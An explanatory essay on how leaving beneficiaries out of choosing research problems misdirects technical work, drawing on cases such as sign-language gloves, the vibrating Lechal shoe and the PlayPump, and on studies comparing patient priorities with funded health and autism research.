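# How leaving beneficiaries out of problem selection misdirects technical research

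## What does it mean to leave beneficiaries out of choosing a research problem?

Problem selection is the decision about which question or need to work on. Researchers and engineers make it before they design or test anything, usually together with whoever pays them. They often make it on behalf of other people, such as disabled people, patients, poor households or, in some fields, people not yet born. These *beneficiaries* are the people or groups whom the researchers say their work will help. Leaving them out of problem selection means deciding what they need without them. They often still take part later in the project, as interviewees, testers or customers.

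Leaving disabled people out of choosing a problem can produce what Liz Jackson, a disabled designer and a founding member of the advocacy group The Disabled List, named a "disability dongle". *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (Jackson, 2019) defines it as an elegant, well-meant but "useless solution to a problem we never knew we had", and says that most come from design schools and the design consultancy IDEO. *Disability Dongle*, a 2022 essay by Jackson, Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams on CASTAC's anthropology blog, describes a cycle of "extraction and abandonment". Students and practitioners prototype something for disabled people, disabled people test it, and the press and prize juries admire it, but it never reaches the market and somebody else later invents it again.

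The essay's main example is Lechal, a shoe that guides blind wearers by vibration. Anirudh Sharma, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Labs, began work on it at a workshop in Pune, India, in 2011. On its website, the company presented the white cane as the problem, arguing that it had changed little in a century while other technology advanced rapidly. Jackson and co-authors reply that the cane has lasted because it is reliable, reasonably cheap and does what blind people need. Lechal did go on sale, and its Amazon ratings averaged 2.5 out of 5 after Jackson and co-authors excluded nine unverified ratings and reviews. Most complaints were about ease of use and navigation, and the listings have since lapsed. A few months after the launch, students at the University of Texas appeared on ABC News for inventing a vibrating shoe for the blind. Two more companies were trying to sell one in 2021.

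This argument rests on chosen cases, with no count of how many assistive prototypes fit the pattern. There is some broader evidence that criticism of this kind does not reach the people who build devices. *The Three Praxes Framework* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of accessibility, chosen from 605 published between 2011 and 2025. It found that critical writing about disability and power rarely informs the design of devices, even though both kinds of work appear at the same conferences.

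### Beneficiaries, users and affected publics

A *user* handles the product, but a beneficiary may not. A patient in surgery, for example, benefits from a monitor that only the anaesthetist uses. An *affected public* is broader still and includes everyone who bears the effects of a technology, whether or not they use it. *Inclusive design, sustainability and ethical concerns*, a chapter from a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, describes how a roll-out of food delivery robots in Pittsburgh came to a halt after wheelchair users complained that the robots were blocking ramps and narrow roads. The robots' users were the people ordering food, so the developers could have consulted all of them and still not learned about the blocked ramps.

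Problem selection also happens at more than one scale. A *research agenda* is the set of problems that a field, a funder or a laboratory works on over time, and it can take shape without any one person having chosen it. *Research taste* is an individual researcher's judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Supervisors try to teach it, and some people have tried to measure it. A researcher can have what colleagues recognise as excellent taste, because they are good at spotting tractable and new problems, and still know very little about the lives the work is supposed to improve.

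### Four points at which beneficiaries can come in

A project can involve beneficiaries in choosing the problem, designing a solution, testing the prototype, and deploying the result. They can change less at each successive stage.

Suppose an engineer is considering a vibrating shoe to guide blind people. Before the engineer commits to the idea, a blind person can say that their cane works well but the bus announcements don't. During design, the same person can say where on the foot the vibration should go. During testing they can report that they missed a left turn, and at deployment they can decline to buy the shoe. Each round of consultation takes the earlier decisions as given, so the later rounds can improve the shoe, but by then the engineer is no longer asking whether someone who has a cane needs it.

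Late consultation can at most cancel the project. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of incidents and found that outside feedback (public backlash, criticism from advocacy groups, investigative reporting) had contributed in about half of the cases. But organisations had already deployed 85% of the 91 systems before abandoning them. Cancelling at that stage does not recover the money or the years spent, or start work on a different problem. The team could in principle choose again, but by then it has hired people for particular skills, bought equipment and promised its funder a particular result.

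Scholars of public engagement with science worked through this question in studying nanotechnology and genetically modified crops. *See through science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004) argued that engagement had to move "upstream" because the public wanted to discuss not only risk but also who owns a technology, who benefits from it, and what purposes it will serve. *Moving engagement upstream* (Rogers-Hayden et al., 2007) describes upstream as the time before significant research and development decisions "become locked in".

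Involving beneficiaries early still achieves little if the researchers decide what is discussed. In an August 2019 talk, *Engaging in disability as a creative practice*, Jackson objected to co-design, the practice of designing together with users, because the institution decides when and how disabled people take part. The CASTAC essay makes this objection to Innomake, a €3,200 obstacle-detecting system for shoes whose makers advertise the involvement of disabled people at every stage. It argues that the designer picks the participants, the questions and the answers that count, so the participants only validate a use the designer had already imagined. The objection seems overstated in this case. Markus Raffer, one of the two men behind Innomake, took up the idea because of his own visual impairment, so a beneficiary was among the people choosing the problem. Whether his wish for the device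 tells us much about what other blind people want is a separate question.

Reviews of assistive technology mostly find that projects involve users late, rather than when choosing the problem. *Investigating socially assistive systems from system design and evaluation* (2021) describes testing with end users as conventional, yet only 22 of its 65 studies reported involving them in design. Of the 19 studies of digital tools for older people with chronic illness in *Information and Communication Technologies for Chronic Disease Self-Management in Adults* (March 2026), four involved older people or their carers in design, and two of these studies did so only through usability tests near the end. By contrast, every study of technology for people with visual impairments in *Assessing the implementation of user-centred design standards on assistive technology* (2023) reported some user involvement,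 though rarely at all stages.

*Involving Older People With Frailty or Impairment in the Design Process* (Wegener, Bergschöld and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging figure for the early stage. Across the 22 health-technology studies it reviewed, older people took part in identifying needs in 64%, developing the concept in 27%, prototyping in 41% and the final evaluation in 68%. The review included only studies that explained how they had involved older people, so it cannot show how common involvement is. Every project was developing a digital health technology, so even when older people helped identify needs, the solution was going to be digital.

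The same restriction is starker in AI. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) coded 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI as the solution. Of the 68 that gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so once. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a later catalogue of 131 projects, shows a quite different pattern. It records participation in problem formulation for 85 projects, more than for any other stage, and in model development for nine.

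The two counts conflict less than they seem to. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions, many of them community-led, and warns against using the totals to estimate prevalence. The catalogue does show that early involvement is feasible, since dozens of projects have a public record of it. The other evidence is less encouraging about ordinary practice. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes problem definition as often remaining with experts, and *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) found few governance tools that end users or affected communities could use in the early stages. Chappidi and Singh note, citing earlier work, that most responsible AI toolkits are built on the assumption that someone has already decided to build a system.

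### The Royal Society's position

Official advice now favours involving disabled people early. The Royal Society's *Disability technology* (2025), published in June, draws on a survey of more than 800 disabled people in the UK, focus groups, roundtables and an expert committee, many of whose members have lived experience of disability. The third of its *Recommendations* is that developers should involve disabled people meaningfully "from the outset", from a product's conception to its end-of-life. Hamied Haroon, a medical imaging researcher who sits on a Royal Society subgroup of disabled scientists, says in the accompanying statement, *Work with disabled people to design transformative digital assistive tools* (2025), that nobody should be developing assistive technologies without disabled people "front and centre of the process".

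The report names "inclusivity as an afterthought" as one of ten barriers to good assistive technology, and its examples of bad practice are mundane. One developer recruited disabled testers and sent them a non-disclosure agreement in a format they could not read. In the same research, more than half of the disabled people surveyed who use digital assistive technology said they could not live the way they do without it, so Jackson should not be read as rejecting the technology as a whole. Any objections these users have are to particular choices about what to make.

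The "outset" in the recommendation is the outset of a product, when somebody may already have decided to build it and chosen its purpose. The report's last chapter covers an earlier stage by listing applications that disabled people themselves proposed, though the Royal Society does not say that anyone should build them. The surveys, reviews and roundtables behind the report do not compare projects that involved people early with projects that did not, so while the report is good evidence of what a national academy now thinks proper, it is weaker evidence that the advice works.

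### Mismatch, rejection and misdirection

Someone who complains that researchers are working on the wrong things may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

*Mismatch* is a measured difference between what beneficiaries want studied and what researchers study. Measuring it requires a list of priorities from a fair sample of beneficiaries and a count of the research done, sorted into the same categories and covering roughly the same years. The list can be biased because people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and counting papers can mislead because it gives an inexpensive questionnaire the same weight as a ten-year trial. Even a well-measured mismatch does not show whose priorities are right, because patients may rank first a cure that nobody yet knows how to look for.

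*Rejection* means beneficiaries refusing, abandoning or publicly opposing a solution or study meant for them. The evidence is conduct or testimony, such as unsold stock, devices left in drawers, withdrawals from a study and open letters. It is fairly easy to find, but one also needs to know how many people rejected the thing and why. In The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry's Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn*, the writer asks, among other things, whether a $40,536 stair-climbing wheelchair would fit in a Nissan Versa. When a picture of a stair-climbing wheelchair circulated on Twitter in 2022, the writer Ani Kayode Somtochukwu labelled it "machine nobody asked for" and drew an arrow to the ramp beside the stairs. The Daily Beast writer's question is an objection to the design, while Somtochukwu was objecting to the choice of problem. Sales figures would not distinguish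 the two objections, and neither would a finding like the one Wegener and colleagues cite from earlier research, that older people often reject technology when its developers see things differently from them.

*Misdirection* occurs when a research team works on one problem although working on another within its reach would help its beneficiaries more. The definition covers only problems within the team's reach because a haptics engineer, for example, cannot simply turn to housing policy. Nobody observes how much working on the other problem would have helped, because the team did not do that work, and even the benefits of the work it did may take a decade to appear.

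Misdirection can also occur without either of the other two. Beneficiaries may ask for a modest improvement, get it and use it gratefully, even though researchers could have spent the same five years on something much more useful. No one had the chance to reject the more useful device, because it was never built.

The historical record is not much help. Chappidi and Singh searched a database of 2,109 entries and found 91 abandoned AI systems that fitted their criteria, only about 5% of which had ended at the proposal stage. Their survey of practitioners added 12 abandoned projects, many of which had stopped before deployment, so early abandonment may well be common but unpublished. Both sources also cover only projects that somebody considered, so they omit problems that no one proposed.

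A charge of misdirection therefore has to rest on indirect evidence. Anyone who makes it should be able to name another problem, show that the team could have worked on it, and give some reason to think that this work would have helped more. If the white cane is as good as its users say, the shoe was unnecessary, but that does not show what Sharma should have worked on instead.

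## What happened when engineers built for people they had not asked?

The case of the vibrating shoe doesn't show what its inventor should have worked on instead. The longer histories of the sign-language glove and the PlayPump come closer, because in both the intended beneficiaries said what they would rather have had. Engineers have been reinventing the glove since the 1980s. The PlayPump is a children's roundabout that pumps drinking water, which donors paid to install in southern Africa in the 2000s.

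### Sign-language gloves

American Sign Language (ASL) has its own vocabulary and grammar, distinct from those of English. Signers can also spell English words letter by letter using a manual alphabet of 26 handshapes, but they do this in limited cases, mostly for scientific or foreign vocabulary. Several of the best-known sign-language gloves could recognize only the alphabet.

In 1983 Gary Grimes, an engineer at Bell Labs, invented a glove to replace the computer keyboard. His patent, *Digital data entry glove interface device*, describes pads that detect what the thumb is touching, sensors for bent knuckles, and switches for tilt. The letters K and P need similar handshapes, so the circuit distinguishes them by whether the thumb points up or down. The wearer twists the forearm to enter each letter. Grimes designed one version for deaf people who knew the manual alphabet but could not type.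 For a second version he invented a different set of hand signals that were more efficient for entering data.

The first glove intended for conversation between deaf and hearing people came from Stanford University in 1988, as Michael Erard recounts in *Why Sign-Language Gloves Don't Help Deaf People* (The Atlantic, 2017). James Kramer and Larry Leifer's "talking glove" turned fingerspelling into synthetic speech, played through a small speaker hung around the neck. Anderson (1988), in *'Talking' Glove Brings High-Tech Help to Deaf-Blind*, describes how the hearing person typed a reply, which the wearer read on a screen strapped to the arm or, if deaf-blind, on a Braille display.

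The Stanford team did consult several deaf and deaf-blind people in California by having them try the glove, but trying a finished device is very different from choosing what to build. Kramer set up a company to sell the technology. In September 1995 it released a fingerspelling package for US$3,500, not including the glove, according to *Kramer's Talking Glove Project*, a page on Stanford's website.

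The next glove to become famous did less than the Stanford system. In 2001 Ryan Patterson, a high-school student in Colorado, fitted ten sensors to a leather golf glove, which sent fingerspelled letters to a screen. He won the grand prize at the Intel International Science and Engineering Fair and a $100,000 scholarship. But a sighted person who can fingerspell an English word can usually also write it on a notepad, which is much cheaper. The Stanford system had offered deaf-blind people something that a notepad could not.

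Jose Hernandez-Rebollar, a doctoral student in electrical engineering at George Washington University, set out to build a glove that recognised whole signs. He had previously worked on antenna control for a large telescope in Mexico, and was struck that most languages had electronic translation but ASL did not. Lindsay (2003), in *The Sound of One-Hand Signing*, reports that his supervisor was doubtful because Hernandez-Rebollar had no experience in the area and other researchers seemed to have covered most of it already. These doubts were about whether the problem was tractable and new, which are the usual questions of research taste. By Lindsay's account, it was still unclear whether deaf people wanted the glove when it was already working.

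Hernandez-Rebollar's AcceleGlove recognised 173 words, getting the easy ones right more than 95% of the time and the hard ones 60–70%. While testing it, he met two camps among deaf people. One saw no reason to refuse a useful technology. Andy Lange, president of the National Association of the Deaf, described the other in CBS News' *Talking Glove Speaks For The Deaf*: "Some feel that being deaf is not a deficiency." Batista reported in *Glove Won't Speak for the Deaf* (2003) that many deaf people were also wary of a machine that could handle only a few hundred words.

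Corinne Vinopol, who headed the laboratory where Hernandez-Rebollar did much of the work, made the best argument for the AcceleGlove. She was thinking of immigrant families in which a deaf child learns ASL and English at school while the parents speak only Spanish, until parents and child can hardly talk to each other. A glove that translated signs into spoken Spanish might help them. The problem is real and specific, but 173 words would not have done much to solve it. Hernandez-Rebollar expected to have a one-handed glove on sale in 2004 and a two-handed one in 2005. According to Erard, none of the gloves that followed Patterson's had reached the market by 2017.

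### SignAloud and the open letter

Two second-year students at the University of Washington, Navid Azodi in business administration and Thomas Pryor in aeronautics, made SignAloud, the glove that provoked an organised reply. In April 2016 they won a $10,000 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize, which drew applicants from 77 colleges. The prize programme credited the gloves with the "potential to revolutionize communication" for people who cannot speak or hear. In the University of Washington's announcement, *UW undergraduate team wins $10,000 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize* (2016), Azodi explained that the idea "initially came out of our shared interest in invention and problem solving", and that they also believed communication to be a human right. The announcement names the campus workshop and the mentor who helped them, but doesn't mention any deaf person.

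A video of the gloves spread quickly. In *Deaf People Don't Need New Communication Tools: Everyone Else Does*, Lu (2016) describes watching it appear on the Facebook pages of hearing friends, who were sure it would transform deaf people's lives. Another deaf writer objected in The Daily Dot that such devices seem to improve access in principle but greatly inconvenience deaf people and almost never work efficiently.

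Lance Forshay, who directs the university's ASL programme, told Erard that at first he had not wanted to deal with SignAloud, because such gloves were "a repeated phenomenon or fad", but the press coverage changed his mind. He wrote a six-page open letter with Kristi Winter, who also teaches ASL, and the linguist Emily Bender. It drew on comments from deaf people, and 19 colleagues endorsed it. The three addressed it to the university's press office and did not blame the students. They complained that the gloves could not translate ASL, that the gloves left all the work of communicating to the deaf person, and that hearing people were collecting a prize and publicity for work on a minority's language without involving any of its signers.

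Mack and Tian (2020), in *Why Researchers Working with the Deaf Community Should Learn ASL*, review the same events and ask who could have stopped them. One is hearing and the other is Deaf (many signers capitalize the word to mark a cultural identity). They excuse the students, who had no resources to study needs properly and probably did not know they should. They are less forgiving of the prize-givers, who could have shown the application to a deaf person, and of the press offices at two universities, which could have asked a deaf person whether "translation" was the right word. They also think the gloves might have become useful with more work.

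The point about prizes seems right, and it applies beyond SignAloud. In 2012, a Ukrainian team won $25,000 in Microsoft's student competition for the same idea. When juries reward a device for being clever and well-meant, students have little reason to find out whether anybody wants it.

### What a glove cannot record

The SignAloud gloves measured the position and movement of the wearer's hands and sent the data over Bluetooth to a computer. Software compared the data with stored gestures, and when it found a match, a loudspeaker spoke the associated word. This would be translation if signs came one at a time, the hands carried all of the meaning, and ASL used English word order.

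ASL signers run signs together, so the handshape of one sign starts changing toward the next, and software has trouble finding the boundary. They place signs in the space around the body and can use that arrangement to convey meaning that English would convey through word order. They also express much of the grammar with the face, head and torso. Raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a question, and the signs for LATE and NOT-YET differ only in facial expression.

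Suppose a patient makes the sign for pain while shaking her head, to tell a nurse that she has none. A glove that recognises the sign perfectly will output "pain". Better finger sensors won't help, because her fingers move the same way whether she is reporting pain or denying it. This is why the letter states that "even perfectly functioning gloves would not have access to facial expressions". Engineers can hope to expand a glove's vocabulary with more work, but this limit follows from the decision to use a glove. A camera can at least capture the face, and machine-learning research on sign language now mostly uses video.

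The design of the gloves puts most of the work on the signer, who has to wear them, carry the computer and adjust the speed of signing to suit the machine, while the hearing person only has to listen. The gloves also don't help the signer understand the hearing person's spoken reply. Rachel Kolb, a doctoral student at Emory University who has been deaf from birth, told Erard that gloves "are mainly created/designed to serve hearing people".

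That is a little too strong. Being understood at a pharmacy counter helps the customer as well as the pharmacist, and the Stanford system did give the hearing person a keyboard for replying. A contributor to a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *Gloves that Translate ASL to Speech*, who did not use ASL, thought the value of such a device would depend on the person and that anyone who wanted to turn signs into speech might find it useful. But the critics are right about SignAloud, which translated the deaf person's signs but did not help them understand the reply.

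### What deaf people asked for

When Erard asked deaf people what they would like, most of the answers concerned access to what hearing people say. Kolb said that her friends' favourite fantasy was a pair of glasses that would caption everything hearing people say. Julie Hochgesang, a linguist at Gallaudet University, wanted something more ordinary: "We can't get decent access to communication when we go to the doctor." Erard adds better captioning and interpreting services. Kolb also suggested technology that would encourage hearing people to learn to sign, which would shift some of the effort to them.

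Other evidence also suggests that signers dislike gloves, but there is little of it. Seven deaf people in a focus group for *American Sign Language Recognition Using RF Sensing* (2020) called wearable gloves inaccurate and invasive. The researchers compare wearing them to putting on a mask to speak to someone in another language. They were developing a rival technology based on radio waves, so they stood to benefit from this finding. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (2021), which urges language researchers to work on sign languages, reports that signing communities often reject gloves. It adds that products sold as translators recognise at best fingerspelling or a very limited set of isolated signs.

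This does not mean that deaf people reject automatic translation in general. Interpreters are in short supply, and *Automatic Sign Language Translation Perspectives* (2023), a survey of deaf people in the United States, identified situations in which they might want to use it. In *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a survey covering many countries and sign languages, participants thought that sign-language technology could support access and independence, but many also feared inaccurate translation, the erosion of their culture, and research run by hearing people. The glove makers were right that deaf and hearing people have trouble communicating, but they mistakenly picked a version of the problem that suited a sensor. A few conversations with signers could have prevented this mistake.

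Some glove makers chose the problem for reasons other than helping deaf people. In July 2017 Darren Lipomi, a chemist at the University of California, San Diego, published research on a glove that read the manual alphabet, and news outlets reported that it translated sign language. Lipomi later explained that the aim had been to show soft electronic materials working with cheap wireless circuits. He had used the alphabet because its 26 standard gestures were a hard test for the sensors. That is a sensible problem for materials science. The trouble came from presenting the glove as help for deaf people, which Erard thinks was an afterthought.

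These inventors responded to the criticism. Azodi and Pryor signed the open letter about their own invention, and in *Invention Translates Sign Language Into Speech; Deaf Community Unimpressed* (2016), Azodi told NPR that they were now working more closely with ASL users on new versions. Lipomi added a correction about the wording of his paper and wrote a blog post asking other researchers to take more care.

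Mack and Tian found a 2018 paper on "Talking Gloves" that again promised to translate sign language, reported no contact with deaf people, and tested the device on letters and numbers with people who were probably hearing. Tang and Piper (2026), in *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, report that a prominent online deaf community has for years banned every post that proposes a technology to "help" deaf people. The ban is understandable after thirty years of gloves, but it also leaves engineers who want to ask before building with one fewer place to do so.

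### The PlayPump

Nobody had to wear a sign-language glove. The PlayPump is a harder case, because it often replaced something that people were already using.

The PlayPump is an ordinary piston pump with a roundabout in place of the handle. Children push the roundabout and ride on it, and its rotation lifts groundwater into a 2,500-litre tank seven metres above the ground. People draw the water from a tap, and any excess flows back into the borehole. Roundabout Outdoor, the South African advertising company that developed the system, sells advertisements on two of the tank's four sides and reserves the other two for messages about health and education. The revenue is supposed to pay for maintenance.

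The advertising was the part that interested water engineers. Clarissa Brocklehurst, then head of water and sanitation at UNICEF, explained why in FRONTLINE/World's *Interview with Clarissa Brocklehurst*, recorded in October 2009. A pump, she said, is "only as good as its first breakdown", and a village without spare parts soon has no working pump. Advertising that paid for a pump's repairs would have solved a problem that handpump users certainly had.

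Donors were enthusiastic. The World Bank gave Roundabout Outdoor its Development Marketplace Award in 2000. In September 2006, US First Lady Laura Bush announced US$16.4 million in funding over three years from two US government bodies, the Case Foundation and another private foundation. PlayPumps International, the non-profit that ran the expansion, planned to have 4,000 pumps in ten African countries by 2010, bringing water to as many as 10 million people.

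Those targets imply that each pump would serve up to 2,500 people. At the advertised output of 1,400 litres an hour, ten hours of uninterrupted play would supply each person with 5.6 litres a day. In Mozambique, people familiar with the pumps said that filling the 2,500-litre tank took about four hours of continuous pumping. At that rate, less than half the advertised one, ten hours would supply each person with only 2.5 litres. Brocklehurst's summary was that "the sums just didn't work out". A donor could have done the first calculation from the promoters' own figures, without visiting a village.

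### What the users told UNICEF

With support from the charity World Vision, UNICEF inspected pumps and interviewed users in South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia in August and September 2007. Its report, *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System* (2007), is more favourable than the pump's later reputation would suggest. UNICEF called the pump innovative and robust. It broke down less often than the usual rural handpumps, and the distance between borehole and tap made contamination unlikely. It provided free water and gave children somewhere to play in places with few playgrounds, and villagers spent no time or money maintaining it. In Mozambique, about 60% of the communities visited said that the maintenance teams came and responded promptly. UNICEF thought that minor modifications would improve the technology, but said that the way PlayPumps International and its partners were installing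 it needed "serious and urgent revision".

In Zambia, users at 63% of the sites visited said that nobody had consulted them adequately or offered them a choice of technology, and that they preferred the handpump the installers had removed. That figure very likely represents only five sites out of eight. UNICEF's other Zambian figures are 38% of tanks left completely blank, 75% carrying no advertisements, and 25% of pumps needing repair, and eight is the smallest number of sites that gives all four percentages after rounding. Complaints at five sites are a good reason to stop and ask questions, but they don't show how most users felt, especially since more than 90% of the roughly 900 PlayPumps then in existence were in South Africa.

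The interviews explain the preference. When the children were at school or tired of the roundabout, adults had to turn it, and in practice this meant women. Every woman interviewed in Zambia disliked doing it, and at one site adults were paying children to play on it. In Mozambique and South Africa some women did not mind, though those in Mozambique were embarrassed when strangers who did not know it was a pump could see them on it. Children complained of dizziness and falls, and one had broken an arm. Women with a handpump could fetch water at any hour without being watched.

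Water professionals objected to the price. A PlayPump cost about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier, though many partners had expected the price to fall to about $4,500. A donor could have spent the same money on several boreholes or wells with ordinary handpumps and supplied far more people. Many partners also criticised putting PlayPumps mainly on boreholes that already had a pump while some schools had no safe water.

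Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to demonstrating misdirection. The alternative was available at a known price, the same money could have bought it, and some of the beneficiaries had asked for it by name. However, the charge applies more to the donors than to the engineers. An advertising company in Johannesburg perhaps could not have drilled wells in Zambia, and its pump did suit some places. UNICEF recommended installing it only in schools or similar institutions, and only on boreholes that had never had another pump, unless the community asked for one. Two years later, Brocklehurst still held that it might suit a school but did not suit a village.

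The villagers were also in a weaker position than the deaf critics of SignAloud, who could ignore the gloves and write to the newspapers. A village whose handpump was gone could only push the PlayPump's roundabout or find water somewhere else. Three-quarters of the PlayPumps visited in Zambia did not display contact details for the maintenance team. One Zambian school had a phone number for a member of the installation team but had still been waiting five months for someone to fix a tap.

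The UNICEF country offices that tried the pump concluded that it was not a good option for their programmes. By the time of Brocklehurst's interview, the Case Foundation and PlayPumps International had announced they would give their stock of pumps to another organisation, and they continued to fund water projects. UNICEF's visits and interviews took two months and came seven years after the World Bank's award and almost a year after the $16.4 million.

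### Why failure stories prove less than they seem to

People tell these two stories because the projects went wrong, which limits what the stories can show about consultation in general. To find out whether failing to ask beneficiaries makes a project more likely to fail, one would need to compare the failure rates of projects whose designers asked and projects whose designers did not. A collection of notorious failures gives neither rate. If 90 of every 100 new devices failed regardless of whom the designers talked to, a critic could still find many real examples of devices that failed without consultation, even though consultation made no difference.

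Who was asked and what counts as failure are also less clear than the stories suggest. Kramer tested his glove with deaf-blind people, and Hernandez-Rebollar heard deaf people's doubts while he was still developing his. The PlayPump did badly in a few Zambian villages and may have done well in many South African schools. The deaf people who published objections were mostly academics, ASL teachers and writers, who know the language well but may not want the same things as a deaf person who rarely meets other signers.

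Nobody counts the successes that engineers achieved without consultation. Dean (2002), in *A glove that speaks volumes*, reported for Wired News that instant messaging had improved communication for deaf people so much that one person called it a "godsend". If its developers never consulted a deaf person, then a technology made without deaf people's input helped them more than any of the gloves did. Dean's article was about a glove, which she thought might improve communication even further.

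## How far do research agendas differ from what beneficiaries want studied?

Comparing a whole field's research with its beneficiaries' priorities gives some idea of how often researchers choose problems that beneficiaries would not have chosen, which notorious failures can't show. Nearly all such studies concern health. Most find a gap, but its size depends heavily on how the research is categorized and who is asked.

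For a long time, few people asked patients what they wanted studied. In *A systematic map of studies of patients' and clinicians' research priorities*, Stewart and Oliver (2008) found 148 studies that had asked patients or clinicians for their views on research. Clinicians took part in 131 and patients in 27.

### Drugs and other treatments

The best-known comparison is about osteoarthritis of the knee. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) collected published and unpublished studies of treatments for it and found that 550 (59%) tested drugs and 238 (26%) tested surgery. They also held focus groups and sent out a postal survey. Of 67 respondents, 24 (36%) ranked knee replacement first as a research topic, and 14 (21%) ranked education and advice first.

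In a letter to the BMJ, *Consumer involvement in research is essential* (2000), the same researchers compared what patients used with what scientists studied. Of the patients who answered, 63% had tried physiotherapy, which was the subject of 3.5% of the 930 studies in the researchers' review. 53% had tried education, the subject of 6.5% of the studies, and 23% had tried complementary therapies, the subject of 5.3%.

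People usually cite this work, fairly, to show that patients want research on something other than drugs. But the most popular first choice was knee replacement, and surgery already accounted for a quarter of the studies. The gap between what patients wanted and what was studied is much clearer for education and physiotherapy. The sample was also small, with 67 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample of patients, the 36% figure for knee replacement would have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

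Fifteen years later, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, made a similar comparison across many conditions. For the wishes, they used the ranked lists from 14 priority setting partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on research questions. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, had overseen these partnerships between 2007 and 2013, on conditions including asthma, schizophrenia, eczema and pressure ulcers. The lists held 149 priorities and mentioned 126 treatments. For the research, Crowe and colleagues drew random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The original table contained errors in the non-commercial column, which Crowe and colleagues corrected in an erratum that December.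 These are the corrected figures:

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% (23) | 37% (397) | 86% (689) |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% (29) | 31% (332) | 11% (89) |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, services, diet and others | 59% (74) | 32% (340) | 3% (20) |
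| Treatments counted | 126 | 1,069 | 798 |

The non-commercial column is more informative than the commercial one, because companies that sell drugs are expected to test them, whereas charities and public bodies have no product to sell. Compared with the priorities, drugs were still twice as common in the non-commercial trials, and the mixed group in the third row was about half as common.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The trials could be about any disease, whereas the priorities came from 14 conditions, and for some of these, such as cleft lip and pressure ulcers, a drug is not the obvious treatment. Some of the difference may therefore come from the diseases covered. Crowe and colleagues also put questions that named no treatment under "other", in the third row. One of these asks which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and the answer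 might well be a drug.

A register of trials also tends to miss research that uses other methods, as Crowe and colleagues acknowledge. The National Elf Service's *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities* calls this a critical point and suggests that other databases might have contained more work on non-drug treatments. Because clinicians helped to write the lists, the lists show what patients and clinicians could agree on, which may differ from what patients alone would have asked for.

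### Childhood cancer

In a newer study, *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) compared funded research with 23 questions that children, survivors, families and professionals had chosen together. They obtained details of 452 studies from 30 British funders, worth almost £113 million and funded between January 2020 and July 2025, and matched each study to one or more of the questions.

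The top question on the list is about more effective and kinder treatments. Answering it was a main or secondary aim of 365 studies, which together received £94.2 million. On this evidence, funders were putting most of their money into the research people most wanted.

Five of the 23 questions, however, got nothing. One was how to make hospital a better experience, with better food, internet access, toys and open visiting. It came sixth on the joint list but first when the children ranked the questions themselves. The other four were about moving from child to adult services, the emotional wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as antibiotics and painkillers, and life with a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months.

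Whether this counts as a good match depends partly on how broad the questions are. "Effective and kinder treatments" can cover almost any laboratory work on tumours, and 85% of the studies under that heading were pre-clinical, meaning they had not yet reached patients. All 452 studies matched at least one priority. If Bish and colleagues had split the top question into "more effective" and "kinder", the result might have been quite different. The count also starts in 2020, when the partnership was still collecting questions, so some funders made awards before they could have seen the list.

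Studies of other conditions report similar gaps. Boddy, Cowan and colleagues (2017), in *Does funded research reflect the priorities of people living with type 1 diabetes?*, compared funded research with 859 questions from patients and carers. According to Bish and colleagues, it found that no funding went to the psychosocial effects of living with diabetes. Bish and colleagues also describe a 2023 study of palliative care. Patients, carers and clinicians had ranked how best to provide care outside working hours as the top question, but the study found that it came ninth out of eleven for direct funding.

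Survey wording limits what people can ask for. Some of the diabetes questions came from a priority setting partnership. *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement* reports that this partnership asked people which questions about *treatments* they would like research to answer. Someone who mainly wanted to know what causes diabetes had no obvious place to say so.

Patients do ask for biological research when they are consulted. The charity Action for M.E. surveyed 1,144 people about research priorities for myalgic encephalomyelitis, an illness with no known cause or available treatment, and offered them 13 options. *Consulting patients in setting priorities in Myalgic Encephalomyelitis (M.E.) research* (Childs, Robinson and colleagues, 2015) reports that disease processes were among the top five.

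### Autism

Researchers have documented the gap most thoroughly in autism. British funders made 106 awards for autism research between 2007 and 2011, worth almost £21 million. Pellicano, Dinsmore and Charman (2014) report in *What should autism research focus upon?* that 56% of the money went to biology, brain and cognition, 18% to treatments and interventions, 5% to services and 1% to societal issues.

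They then surveyed 1,517 people: 122 autistic adults, 849 relatives, 426 practitioners and 120 autism researchers. Respondents rated 13 research questions, picked the three most important, and only then saw how funders had spent the money. Among autistic adults, 61% picked the question of how public services can best meet autistic people's needs. Relatives, practitioners and researchers most often picked how to improve autistic people's life skills. The most common response to the spending in all four groups was "dissatisfied".

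The researchers largely agreed with everybody else. Two-thirds of them picked life skills and half picked services. Pellicano and colleagues concede that the researchers may have been giving the answer that looked best, although junior and senior researchers expressed similar views in interviews and focus groups. If the researchers meant what they said, the gap in British autism research was between what funders paid for and what both scientists and autistic people thought important.

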